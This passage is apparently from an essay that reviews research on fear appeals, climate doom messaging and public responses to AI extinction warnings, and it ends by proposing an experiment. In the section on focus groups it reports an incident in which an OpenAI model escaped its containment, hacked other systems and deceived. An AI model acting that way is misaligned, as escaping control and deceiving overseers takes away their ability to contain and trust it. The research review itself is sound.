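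Who is in danger may also matter. In a 1965 experiment by Powell, a more frightening message had an effect of −0.52 when the threat was to the listener, 0.84 when it was to the listener's family, and 0.01 when it was to the nation. Each version had fewer than 30 people, so these numbers are very uncertain, but they are consistent with Yudkowsky's decision to write about children in TIME.

Fear appeals that recommended doing something once had an average effect size of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those that recommended a repeated behavior. This favors some political actions over healthy habits, because calling a senator or pledging to march takes only a few minutes. Working on alignment takes years, so the same frightening message might recruit marchers better than it keeps researchers motivated.

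The experiments also provide little evidence about researchers who have lived with the forecast for years. The average participant was about 23 years old, and more than half of the samples consisted of university students. Most studies measured the outcome on the same day as the message, so they could detect an immediate loss of interest in flossing, for example, but not the slow exhaustion that Valentine described among people worried about AI.

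Audiences for AI warnings also disagree about whether the threat exists, which was rarely an issue in studies of cancer or tetanus. The credibility of the speaker probably matters more in such a dispute. Tannenbaum and colleagues could not test this across their whole collection because most studies gave too little information about the source. But one study they included, by Fukada in 1975, varied both credibility and efficacy in messages about syphilis tests, with 76 women in each comparison:

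| Source | Effect of more fear when efficacy was low | Effect of more fear when efficacy was high |
|---|---|---|
| Low credibility | −0.19 | 0.31 |
| High credibility | 0.58 | 0.89 |

A credible source with a low-efficacy message did better than a less credible source with a high-efficacy one. If AI warnings work the same way, adding a plan to a forecast will help less with listeners who already think the speaker is an alarmist. Hearing the forecast from someone they trust could help more.

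When a danger is political, protest can also be a useful response, because it can close a reactor or persuade a politician to regulate a company. Witte, however, says that people living beside a nuclear reactor may deal with their fear through angry protests, and classes these with denial as ways of managing an emotion without reducing the danger. That makes sense for skin cancer, which anger can't prevent. But under Witte's definitions, an angry march against AI companies in Washington could count as a failure to deal with the danger, even though MIRI is asking people to march because it thinks that could help stop the companies. Political messages may also provoke less resentment of the speaker. *The effects of fear appeals on reactance in climate change communication* (2024) reports that appeals about policy caused less of it than appeals to individuals.

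## What climate research says about fatalistic messages

Of the threats researchers have used to test bleak forecasts, climate change is the most like AI extinction. It threatens the whole world, individuals can do little about it, and any remedy depends on governments and companies. Researchers have tested frightening climate messages on tens of thousands of people. A few have told participants that it is too late to act, which hardly any researchers have done in studies of smoking or tetanus.

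### The dispute over doomism

Doomism is the belief that it is too late to address climate change and that catastrophe is inevitable. Stuart (2025) argues in *I have no future* that the despair it produces undermines action and harms people's mental health. The climate scientist Michael Mann has said that doomism "has overtaken denial" as a threat to the movement, according to SciComm Bites' *Climate Doom Sometimes Works*. Like people who deny climate change, people who think catastrophe is certain may see no reason to cut emissions. But Mann added that doom can be empowering for people who don't get stuck in it.

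Scientific American's *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here's How to Stimulate Climate Action* contrasts Mann's view with David Wallace-Wells's 2019 book *The Uninhabitable Earth*, which describes the suffering that awaits people if they don't address climate change. That forecast is conditional, like the one in Yudkowsky's TIME article, so it isn't doomism by Stuart's definition. People in this dispute often use "doom" for both frightening forecasts and claims that nobody can do anything, but someone could welcome the forecasts and still object to the claims of hopelessness.

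Undark's opinion article *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) argues that optimism doesn't always lead to action and that pessimism sometimes helps. It also suggests that the popularity of hopeful messages may explain why so many climate scientists keep their grim views to themselves. MIRI makes a similar complaint about people who work on AI.

Mann and Stuart can argue that climate doomism is false as well as discouraging, because the science shows that people can still limit the warming. A climate scientist can therefore be both honest and encouraging. Yudkowsky's critics can't refute a 95% p(doom) in the same way, so a speaker who believes that number may have to choose between candor and encouragement.

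### The 63-country tournament

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 messages and exercises that behavioral scientists had proposed for encouraging climate action. The researchers randomly gave each of 59,440 participants from 63 countries one of the 11 or, as a control, a passage from Dickens's *Great Expectations*.

In the doom-and-gloom condition, people rated how hopeful, scared or helpless they felt about the climate, read a bleak account with pictures, and then rated their feelings again. They read that climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought, and that anyone who worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". The account described what climate change could do but didn't address whether anyone could stop it, so it was closer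 to a frightening message that leaves out efficacy than to a fatalistic one.

Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies, and said whether they would share a climate tip on social media. Finally, they could earn real trees by doing a dull task. Each page showed 60 numbers, and people had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Every completed page earned one tree, up to eight.

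| Outcome | Effect of the doom message | Best result among the 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | No clear effect | +2.3%, from making climate change feel closer to home |
| Support for climate policies | No clear effect on average | +2.6%, from writing a letter to a future adult |
| Willingness to share the tip | +12.1% | The doom message |
| Trees planted | Fewer than in the control group | None did better than the control group |

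The same message therefore raised one outcome and lowered another. Two of the researchers concluded in Scientific American that both sides of the dispute were partly right, since doom messages help spread the word but can make individual effort seem futile.

The sharing result is hard to reconcile with resignation. People who had just read about unimaginable terrors were more willing than anyone else to share a practical tip, that cutting out meat and dairy for two meals a day could reduce food-related emissions by 60%. However, sharing takes only a click, and the 12.1% refers to people who said they were willing to do it.

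The tree-planting result looks like resignation, and Jay Van Bavel, one of the two researchers who wrote for Scientific American, has treated it that way. Resilience's *How to talk about climate change and the problem with doomerism* (2024), which he wrote with the psychologist Dominic Packer, calls doom and gloom "the absolute worst for motivating action". The published study, however, gives helplessness as only one possible explanation.

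There are good reasons for that caution. Three other treatments also reduced tree planting, including the letter to a future adult, in which people described everything they had done and wanted to do for the planet. That exercise is unlikely to cause despair, and it raised policy support more than any other treatment. The four treatments that reduced planting also took the longest, so people may have lost patience before they reached the planting task. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the 11 treatments increased planting, but the doom message was not one of them, and some treatments still reduced planting. More than half of the control group completed all eight pages of the task, which left little room for any message to increase planting.

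Even if the doom message discouraged people, it may have discouraged them only from planting trees. Someone who has just learned how large the problem is could reasonably decide that eight trees won't solve it and still vote for a carbon tax. The message had no clear average effect on support for such policies.

The doom message's effect on policy support depended on how strongly people already believed in climate change. Participants' belief averaged 85.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, but among those who scored below about 65, the message reduced support for climate policies. The audience for a warning about AI extinction probably includes far more people with that much doubt about the threat. The doom message also made people more willing to share the tip, even if they generally doubted climate change, so a campaigner who looked only at shares would not notice the lost support.

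Another treatment emphasized what people can achieve together. Participants read that there was still time to make a difference, that countries had acted together to restore the ozone layer, and that protests had led five Midwestern governors to plan a network of electric car chargers. The message increased support for climate policies among people with moderate to high belief in climate change, and it increased that belief even among skeptics.

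### Telling people it is too late

The most direct test of hopelessness comes from Morris, Chrysochou and colleagues, in *Optimistic vs. Pessimistic Endings in Climate Change Appeals*. They used the story of a young American beekeeper who explains that changing weather is killing honeybees, and changed only how it ended:

- In the optimistic ending, young beekeepers are speaking out about climate change and will do something about it.
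- In the pessimistic ending, the world would crumble about four years after losing its honeybees, and people are heading for very big trouble if they don't act.
- In the fatalistic ending, the bees keep dying and, whatever anyone does, "it's just too late to turn things around".

The first two experiments compared the optimistic and pessimistic endings. In one, 200 Americans read the story and rated the risk from global warming on a scale from 0 to 7. The average was 5.66 after the pessimistic ending and 5.20 after the optimistic one, a difference just short of statistical significance. In the other, 449 people watched versions of a video that differed only in the last six seconds, then read the matching text. The averages were 5.56 and 5.17, respectively, and this difference was significant. Both differences were about a quarter of a standard deviation, close to the average effect of fear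 appeals.

The fatalistic ending appeared in a third experiment, with 1,115 people from a nationally representative panel. This time the main question was whether people agreed that "my actions have an influence on climate change". Answers were almost identical across the three endings, so telling people that it was too late did not noticeably weaken their belief that their actions mattered. With about 370 people in each group, the experiment would very likely have detected a drop of a quarter of a standard deviation.

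This is the best evidence so far against the simple claim that hopeless messages make people feel powerless, but it has some weaknesses. The fatalistic ending was a short paragraph after a long and mostly cheerful story. People rated the fatalistic ending 2.98 for positivity and the pessimistic one 3.36, so many of them may have barely noticed the difference. The question is also ambiguous, because a person who flies every week could agree that their actions influence the climate without thinking that anyone can save it. And it measures a belief, so it can't show whether people became less willing to act.

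Morris and colleagues made a stronger claim, that the bleaker endings increase people's belief that their behavior matters. They reasoned that these endings stirred up more emotion, and people who felt more emotion were more likely to think their actions counted. But the average belief did not rise. People who already care about the climate may feel more when they read about dying bees and also think that their actions matter, in which case the emotion didn't cause the belief.

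*Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports another experiment, in which a fatalistic message made people more fatalistic about the virus but had no overall effect on their support for measures against it. The researchers' analysis suggests that two effects canceled out. Some people became fatalistic and supported the measures less, while others reacted against the message and supported them more. This resembles the split among readers of the "Death With Dignity" post, some of whom lost heart while others decided to work on alignment. The analysis relies on the same kind of correlation as the beekeeper study, so this explanation is only plausible. But an optimistic message did increase support for the measures, so a speaker who chose the fatalistic one would have missed that increase.

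Fatalistic messages could also lead people to deny the danger. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) proposed that dire warnings threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that people protect this belief by doubting global warming. They found that people who held this belief strongly became more skeptical after a dire message that presented the problem as unsolvable, but less skeptical after a dire message that offered solutions.

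The study is too small to be strong evidence. One experiment had 97 Berkeley students, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, and the other had 45 online participants, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*. Ten years later, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) wrote in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* that psychologists still disagreed about whether dire and solvable messages interact in this way.

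### Dark futures and bright ones

In October 2022, Troy, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *Can you picture it?*, ran a preregistered experiment, meaning that they recorded their predictions and analysis plan in advance. They showed 382 American adults one of four blog posts. "Our Dark Climate Future" described the floods, heat and disease of 2040 if people fail to come together. "Our Bright Climate Future" described a 2040 in which they succeed and burning fossil fuels has become illegal. A third post combined the two, and a fourth was about washing hands. People then rated their reactions and their intention to take climate action over the next year, all on scales from 1 to 7:

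| Post | Fear | Hope | Arguing back | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark future | 3.88 | 2.52 | 3.09 | 4.20 |
| Bright future | 2.07 | 3.99 | 3.57 | 3.78 |
| Both futures | 3.21 | 3.09 | 3.54 | 3.68 |
| Handwashing | 1.63 | 3.55 | 2.86 | 3.65 |

The differences in intention were not statistically significant, and the dark post had the highest average, so there is no sign that it discouraged people. However, the post was not fatalistic, because it described what would happen if people failed to act, much as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book does.

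People who felt more fear intended to do more, as did people who felt more hope. The dark post raised fear but lowered hope, so the two effects probably worked against each other. People who read the combined post, which described both futures, were no more hopeful than those who read about washing hands. The dark half came first, which may have weakened the effect of the rest.

People's responses also depended on their collective efficacy, which Troy and colleagues measured before anyone read a post. The fear caused by the dark post seemed to raise intentions by an estimated 0.90 points among people with high collective efficacy but only 0.25 among those with low. This fits the idea from fear-appeal research that fear works best when people think something can help. People with low collective efficacy also argued back more against all three climate posts, and people who argued back intended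 to do less.

The hopeful message was similarly limited, as the bright post made people more hopeful than the handwashing post only if their collective efficacy was above average. People who doubted that their government could act tended to argue with the post. Telling a pessimistic audience that a treaty could prevent extinction may therefore achieve little unless the speaker also gives reasons to think governments would sign one.

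These estimates have the same weakness as the beekeeper study, because the researchers assigned people to posts but not to levels of fear or hope. The participants were also fairly confident, with an average collective efficacy of 5.1 out of 7, so we can learn little from them about people who already think nothing can be done.

### Getting people to take political action

MIRI wants people to put pressure on politicians, and planting trees and eating less meat are poor substitutes for that. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 treatments on 31,324 Americans and measured, among other things, whether people wrote a letter to their representative, which the researchers then delivered.

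The most consistently effective treatment raised advocacy by up to ten percentage points. Researchers gave participants examples of successful campaigns, such as the Sunrise Movement's work for the Inflation Reduction Act, and told them that joining in would make them happier and help them form deep connections with others. Because the treatment combined collective efficacy with these emotional benefits, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Campaigners against superintelligence could promise the same companionship, but they have no comparable victory to cite, and California's best-known bill on the subject was vetoed.

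*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* found that six of the messages shifted several attitudes by one to four percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. A message that changes attitudes may still have little effect on what people are willing to pay for.

### Supporters and suspicious readers

Evidence from outside the laboratory is more favorable to gloom. Sol Hart and two colleagues studied 2,724 email campaigns that the Environmental Defense Fund, an American advocacy group, sent between 2011 and 2020. As SciComm Bites explains, they scored each email with a simple formula:

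net tone = (positive words − negative words) / total words

A 200-word email with ten positive words and 16 negative words would score −0.03. Recipients opened the more negative emails and clicked on their links more often, even when the researchers compared emails on the same topic.

The recipients had signed up for these emails, and Hart pointed out in University of Michigan's *Negative sentiment in environmental advocacy emails boosts engagement* that such people are more likely to be environmentalists and to have strong political interests. The researchers also didn't assign the tone at random, and they measured clicks rather than signatures or donations. Most importantly, an email can be full of negative words without being hopeless, and every click was on a link that offered something to do or read next. The result suggests MIRI could write grimly to its own supporters without losing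 their attention, but not that it could tell them nothing will work.

Less committed readers may find doom messages manipulative. In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) asked 521 British adults to rate how manipulative climate headlines were from 1 to 7. In the control group, doom-style headlines averaged 4.40 and standard ones 3.31. Politics also made a large difference, with right-leaning people finding the standard headlines as manipulative as left-leaning people found the doom headlines.

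People who found the doom headlines more manipulative also intended to do less for the environment. O'Boyle and colleagues suggest that doom messages may undermine people's intentions, but the finding is only a correlation. Someone who dislikes environmental politics could distrust the headlines and plan to do little, however the headlines were written.

The experiment mainly tested whether people could learn to spot doom messages. After a short video about emotional manipulation in the news, the doom headlines' average rose from 4.40 to 5.34, while the standard headlines' average barely changed. Opponents of AI warnings could presumably achieve a similar effect by telling audiences in advance that talk of extinction is a trick.

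A pessimistic speaker doesn't necessarily lose credibility, however. In *Narratives of hope and concern?*, nearly 900 people encountered a climate scientist, Professor Wilson, who was pessimistic, optimistic or neutral. They found the pessimist as credible as the optimist, with average credibility ratings of 5.01 and 5.02, and his tone made no significant difference to their perception of risk or willingness to act. Professor Wilson's audience had probably heard many scientists say similar things about the climate, whereas somebody who gives a 95% p(doom) is contradicting most experts.

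### How AI extinction differs from climate change

Someone who is sure the world will miss its climate target can still help reduce warming, and every reduction spares some people harm. Extinction either happens or doesn't, so a pessimist about AI can improve only the odds. Yudkowsky's bits of dignity were meant to give discouraged researchers some partial success to aim for, but a gain in log odds is much harder to picture than a town that doesn't flood. Telling people "it's too late" therefore takes away more hope when the subject is AI, and the climate experiments may underestimate how discouraging it would be.

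People can also already see warming when they compare a hot summer with the ones they remember, and most of the tournament's participants firmly believed in climate change before they read anything. An audience for AI warnings has to take much more on trust, because nobody has seen a superintelligence. People are therefore likely to dismiss AI warnings more readily than the average participant in these studies dismissed climate warnings. The skeptics who became less supportive of climate policies may be a better guide to how they will react.

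Finally, the recommended actions on climate are familiar. The people Morris and colleagues told that it was too late had probably heard for years that they could help by driving less or voting for cleaner energy, so a single paragraph was unlikely to change their minds. Someone who first learns about AI extinction from a podcast has no such beliefs, so a speaker who says that nothing will work may be much more persuasive. The same listener may also be easier to convince that something would work, and there is a reasonable argument for it. Stopping global warming requires billions of people to change how they travel, eat and heat their homes, while stopping the development of superintelligence would require the cooperation of far fewer companies and governments.

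## What experiments on AI risk messages have measured

Only a few experiments have tested AI warnings, and most measure how dangerous people think AI is but not whether they do anything about it. They do test reactions to AI directly, so readers don't have to assume that people react to superintelligence as they do to cancer or climate change.

### Warnings raise belief in the danger

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, recruited 350 American adults online and gave each of them one of seven news items about AI, including Yudkowsky's recent TIME article. Before and afterward, participants named three events that could cause human extinction within a century, estimated the chance that AI would do it, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

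The average estimate rose after every item, with the largest rise, 11 percentage points, after Yudkowsky's article. Concern rose by 1.3 points both among his readers and among people who watched Gary Marcus argue for a six-month pause, and by 1.5 points among those who saw an Economist item on how to stop AI from going rogue. A demand to shut everything down therefore persuaded people about as well as milder warnings did. With only 50 people per item, the small differences among the leading items could easily be due to chance.

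The study had no control group. Someone who answers a question about AI and extinction, reads an article on the subject and then sees the same question again can guess what answer the researchers hope for. This problem is more serious in a pilot study by Noah C. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for safe AI, because participants were judging how much their own views had changed, which people often misjudge. After spending an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, 79% said they had become more concerned and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

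*The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, an earlier study of Americans and Dutch people, checked for one way warnings might backfire. News items made people more aware of the risk but did not increase the share who wanted the military involved in developing AI. This is mildly reassuring about Landau-Taylor's prediction of a military race, although he was worried about how governments would react, not the public.

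Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest and best-designed experiments on belief, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. All three took place in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

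The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment, and by 0.25 points on the same scale in the third. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, but the 0.31-point increase on that scale was no longer significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as Shendruk and many other critics suspect. They found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed significance after the correction. The third experiment, which had more participants, found a small, insignificant difference in the other direction.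 Critics could still be right about newspapers or parliaments, which have limited time, but readers seem able to worry about both kinds of harm.

But the headlines didn't make extinction people's main worry. Participants in every group thought AI was less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than immediate harm. They also rated the impact of an existential catastrophe, if one happened, about the same as that of the immediate harms. People who took "existential" literally would presumably have rated human extinction as far worse than misinformation, so many participants may have understood the danger only vaguely.

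These experiments provide little evidence about hopelessness because they varied the kind of danger, not what people could do about it. Hoes and Gilardi measured whether participants supported and signed a petition for responsible AI development, but their article reports no results for either measure. They have published their data, so other researchers could examine these outcomes.

### An hour with the book

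Kestin and Soares studied a longer exposure than a few headlines, a Harvard event that lasted about an hour. It consisted of a 13-minute talk by Soares, a 35-minute conversation in which Kestin raised objections, and 13 minutes of questions. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 completed surveys both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

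Most people gave the same answer both times, and those who already knew the arguments moved least:

| How much they had heard before | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

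The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, so it may mean nothing. The pattern among everyone else supports the view that people who are new to the idea of AI extinction are easier to persuade than people who have heard about climate change for years. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience.

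Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unimpressed, the average change among those who stayed would overstate the talk's effect on the whole audience. Soares also helped measure the effect of his own talk, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey.

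The probability question assumed that companies would proceed unimpeded, so a listener who left thinking a treaty was achievable and one who left thinking the situation was hopeless could both have answered 70%. The survey had no question about action that could have distinguished them.

### Fear and hope

The experiment that comes closest to testing hopelessness was for a master's dissertation at Oxford, which Johanna describes in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. The 1,200 American participants either were in a control group or read one of three articles. Each article explained that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear article described only the risks, the hope article emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

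| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Highest after the fear article, then the mixed one, then the hope one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher than in the control group after all three articles, and highest after the hope one, though the three did not differ significantly |
| Support for a six-month pause | Highest after the fear article |
| Intention to read more or talk about the risks | Slightly higher than in the control group after the fear and hope articles |

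The fear article changed some minds, with 9% of its readers calling the risk "extremely high" compared with 2% of the control group. But readers found it less credible than the hope article, which partly offset its effect on perceived risk. This is slight evidence that some readers dismissed the article, even though it didn't claim that extinction was certain.

The seemingly conflicting results for regulation and for a pause make sense if hope comes in two kinds. People who thought regulation would be effective were more likely to support it, which Johanna thinks helps explain why the hope article did well on that question. People who felt generally hopeful were less likely to support a pause. Telling readers that regulation would work gives them a reason to demand it, whereas telling them that experts are making progress may suggest that they can leave the problem to the experts. A campaigner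 who wants a pause should therefore build confidence in the pause itself, since general reassurance could weaken support for it.

The experiment can't prove this, because participants reported their feelings and beliefs after reading, and the researcher didn't assign those feelings and beliefs. It also used only one article of each type, and the hope article changed people's views of both the danger and the remedies. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The fear article left out solutions, whereas a fatalistic one would deny that they exist.

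*How scientific consensus messaging promotes public support* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments on messages about scientific agreement. The messages worked more through hope among people who thought scientists cooperate well, and more through beliefs among people who doubted it. They promoted support for AI research, so they are a poor guide to warnings. But in the climate experiment by Troy and colleagues, a bright future similarly gave hope mainly to people who already believed in collective action.

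### Which harms people say would move them

Campaigners also have to decide whether to mention extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should lead with more familiar harms. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which of 18 messages would make people most likely to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

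They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or best-worst choice. Each person answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the messages at random. The person picked the most compelling of the four and the least compelling. In its simplest form, a message's score is:

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

For example, a message that appeared 100 times, won 20 times and lost 35 times would score −0.15. People have to choose between messages, so they can't give everything they like a high mark, which is a common problem with ratings.

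Of the six themes, jobs ranked first on average, children second, and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers tried to keep the messages similar in length and found that theme mattered more than presentation.

The survey is good evidence about which messages people prefer, but it can't show whether any of them works. Every question has one winner and one loser, so the scores balance out around zero and some theme has to come last. Suppose 2% of people would contact a representative after reading nothing, 8% after reading about extinction and 9% after reading about jobs. If most people could tell that the jobs message was slightly stronger, extinction might come last even though it had quadrupled the number who acted. The survey couldn't detect this because it had no control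 group and didn't measure a real action.

People may also be wrong about what would move them. The message about jobs came first on a question about political action. Yet participants in focus groups, who cared deeply about jobs, rarely connected the danger to politics because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

All four researchers work for organizations with an interest in campaigning: the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want a public movement that leads to strong AI regulation, including rules against catastrophic risks. This gives them a reason to find a message that works, but also to present an uncertain result as practical advice.

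Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score for extinction partly with terror management theory, whose predictions about fear appeals failed in Tannenbaum's review. They suggest that "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" sets off people's defenses against thoughts of death, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Suicide and weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet the paper reports that news of teenagers' suicides after conversations with chatbots produced a surge of public interest, and messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk. Their other explanation, that people engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own lives, fits these results much better.

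### A trial with a real petition

A British trial went further and gave people something to sign. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, an organization that studies social movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong essay by a technology founder, reports that environmental harms scored 100 on the trial's index of willingness to act, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

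Extinction came last in both countries, by two different methods. The environment was the top theme in Britain, but it wasn't among the six themes Trippenbach and colleagues tested, so their American ranking may have missed the most effective message. The British scores are hard to interpret beyond their order, because the essay doesn't explain what a score of zero would mean. More than a quarter of all participants signed a petition for AI regulation, but that figure includes both people who read about extinction and people who didn't.

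Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. The essay's author suggests that people get angry about a data center or a biased hiring program because someone is already harming people they care about. The author also thinks that extinction leaves people feeling powerless because it has no survivors to root for and gives them no role to play. That powerlessness would be an effect of low efficacy, which a message could partly correct by giving people a role. The trial compared different harms, so it can't show whether adding a plan to prevent extinction would have made people more likely to sign.

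The lab's Manifund funding proposal for the research, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a "mobilization gap" between the many people who are worried about AI and the few who join campaigns. That gap is worth studying directly. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had chatbots try to persuade 14,779 people on a range of issues. The chatbots had sizable effects on behavior, including signing real petitions, but there was no evidence that these effects correlated with the effects on attitudes. Giving people information changed their attitudes, but there was no evidence that it drove their actions.

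Those conversations weren't warnings about AI, and a chatbot arguing with one person differs from an article. Still, the result makes it harder to infer what people will do from what they believe. The TIME article raised readers' estimates of extinction risk by 11 points, but that increase may be almost useless for predicting how many of them would have signed a petition. A warning that hardly changes people's p(doom) could also still get them to sign.

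### An incident between two rounds of focus groups

Events can change how people hear the same warning. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reactions while they listen to a message. The participants were conservative and liberal men and women, in separate groups. Engagious published the results in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

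The first-round script, used in late July, gave warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Details then came out about the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and engaged in deception. The August script described this incident instead of the executives' warnings. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and they no longer dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering.

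Engagious attributes the difference to the incident. That is plausible, but the second script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that it is dehumanizing. Focus groups are also small, and nobody randomly assigned people to the scripts.

The finding still matters for the dispute about near-certain forecasts. Conservatives in July dismissed the warning, and a concrete example seems to have helped more than a famous name, without anyone having to lower the stated probability of catastrophe. Participants also supported the six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a speaker who wants those policies may not have to convince people of the extinction risk first.

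Some participants instead doubted that the policies would work. Several liberals worried that companies would flout the rules or that the government would enforce them badly, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators. In fear-appeal research, this is called low perceived response efficacy. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation", and some of the men feared that American rules would not restrain China. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, which is close to what MIRI wants.

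### Protests, petitions and searches

Outside experiments, warnings of extinction have drawn few people to protests. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes some campaigners' move from quietly advising governments to protests and hunger strikes. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, according to the LessWrong essay. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a single proposed data center in Pennsylvania, and the developers' plan did not go ahead. According to the essay, more than 800 community groups across 49 states are organizing against data centers.

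The author takes this as confirmation that extinction is the wrong message. But signing a petition is much easier than traveling to a march, and the two campaigns also differ in how much hope they offer. People in a small town know who can reject a data center and can see that other towns have won, while someone marching against superintelligence has to believe that governments around the world will cooperate. The author also writes that mobilizing harms tend to be "fightable", so the contrast may partly be between a winnable cause and one that looks hopeless.

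Search data show a similar lack of interest. Worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when AI scientists and executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues report that later events, such as the Bletchley Park summit, had little effect. A smaller rise in August 2025 was part of a much larger surge in searches about AI and suicide. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until that surge. But people who fear extinction may use other search terms, and the data end in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out.

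The polls are also hard to interpret. Trippenbach and colleagues say that public concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60%, citing a 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation among other evidence. According to the LessWrong essay, the foundation found a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. Differences in the questions probably explain much of this discrepancy, but it makes both figures unreliable as evidence that warnings have stopped working.

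Losing hope in governments doesn't necessarily stop people from voting either, and may instead change how they vote. *UK AI Compass*, a survey of British opinion, reports that the voters leaving the governing Labour Party are the ones most worried about AI. Those who still think the system can be fixed tend to move to the Greens, while those who have given up on it tend to move to Reform, a right-wing populist party. AI is only one of their reasons for switching, and the survey can't separate cause from effect.

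None of these signs can isolate the effect of a message, particularly in 2026, which brought the Hugging Face incident, the attack on Altman's home, Coxon's resignation and MIRI's advertising campaign. If support for a pause rises by ten points in the next poll, any of these could be the cause. Even if somebody could measure the effect of the incidents, subtracting it wouldn't isolate the effect of the messages, because incidents prompt more warnings and, the focus groups suggest, also make each warning more convincing.

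### The missing experiment

None of these studies gives people the same account of the danger and varies only whether anything can be done about it. An experiment could do so with four messages, worded roughly like this:

| Risk if companies keep building | A response could work | No response will work |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | "There is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone. A treaty could stop it, and here is how." | "There is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone. It is too late for a treaty or anything else." |
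| Near-certain | "There is a 95% chance that AI will kill everyone. A treaty could stop it, and here is how." | "There is a 95% chance that AI will kill everyone. It is too late for a treaty or anything else." |

All four messages would have to include the condition that the percentage applies if companies keep building, since an unconditional p(doom) already includes a guess about the treaty. The messages should also have the same speaker and length. The hopeless versions should describe treaties that failed wherever the hopeful ones describe treaties that worked.

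The researchers would first check that people had noticed the difference, since many readers of the beekeeper story seem to have missed its fatalistic ending. They would then measure belief in the risk, trust in the speaker, support for a treaty, and whether participants took a real action. Participants could write to their representative, for example, and the researchers could deliver the letters, as Goldwert and colleagues did in their climate study.

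Measuring all four would help distinguish the two kinds of demobilization. People who accept the forecast and still trust the speaker but write fewer letters are probably resigned, while people whose belief and trust fall along with their letter-writing are dismissing the warning. To show that a message demobilizes people, the experiment would also need a fifth group that reads about something unrelated. Without it, a hopeless message that raised letter-writing slightly would look harmful next to a hopeful one that raised it a lot.

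The four main groups can answer two separate questions. One is whether hopelessness reduces action on average. The other is whether it does more damage when the risk is near-certain, as Witte's critical point implies:

extra damage = (hopeful − hopeless at near-certain risk) − (hopeful − hopeless at moderate risk)

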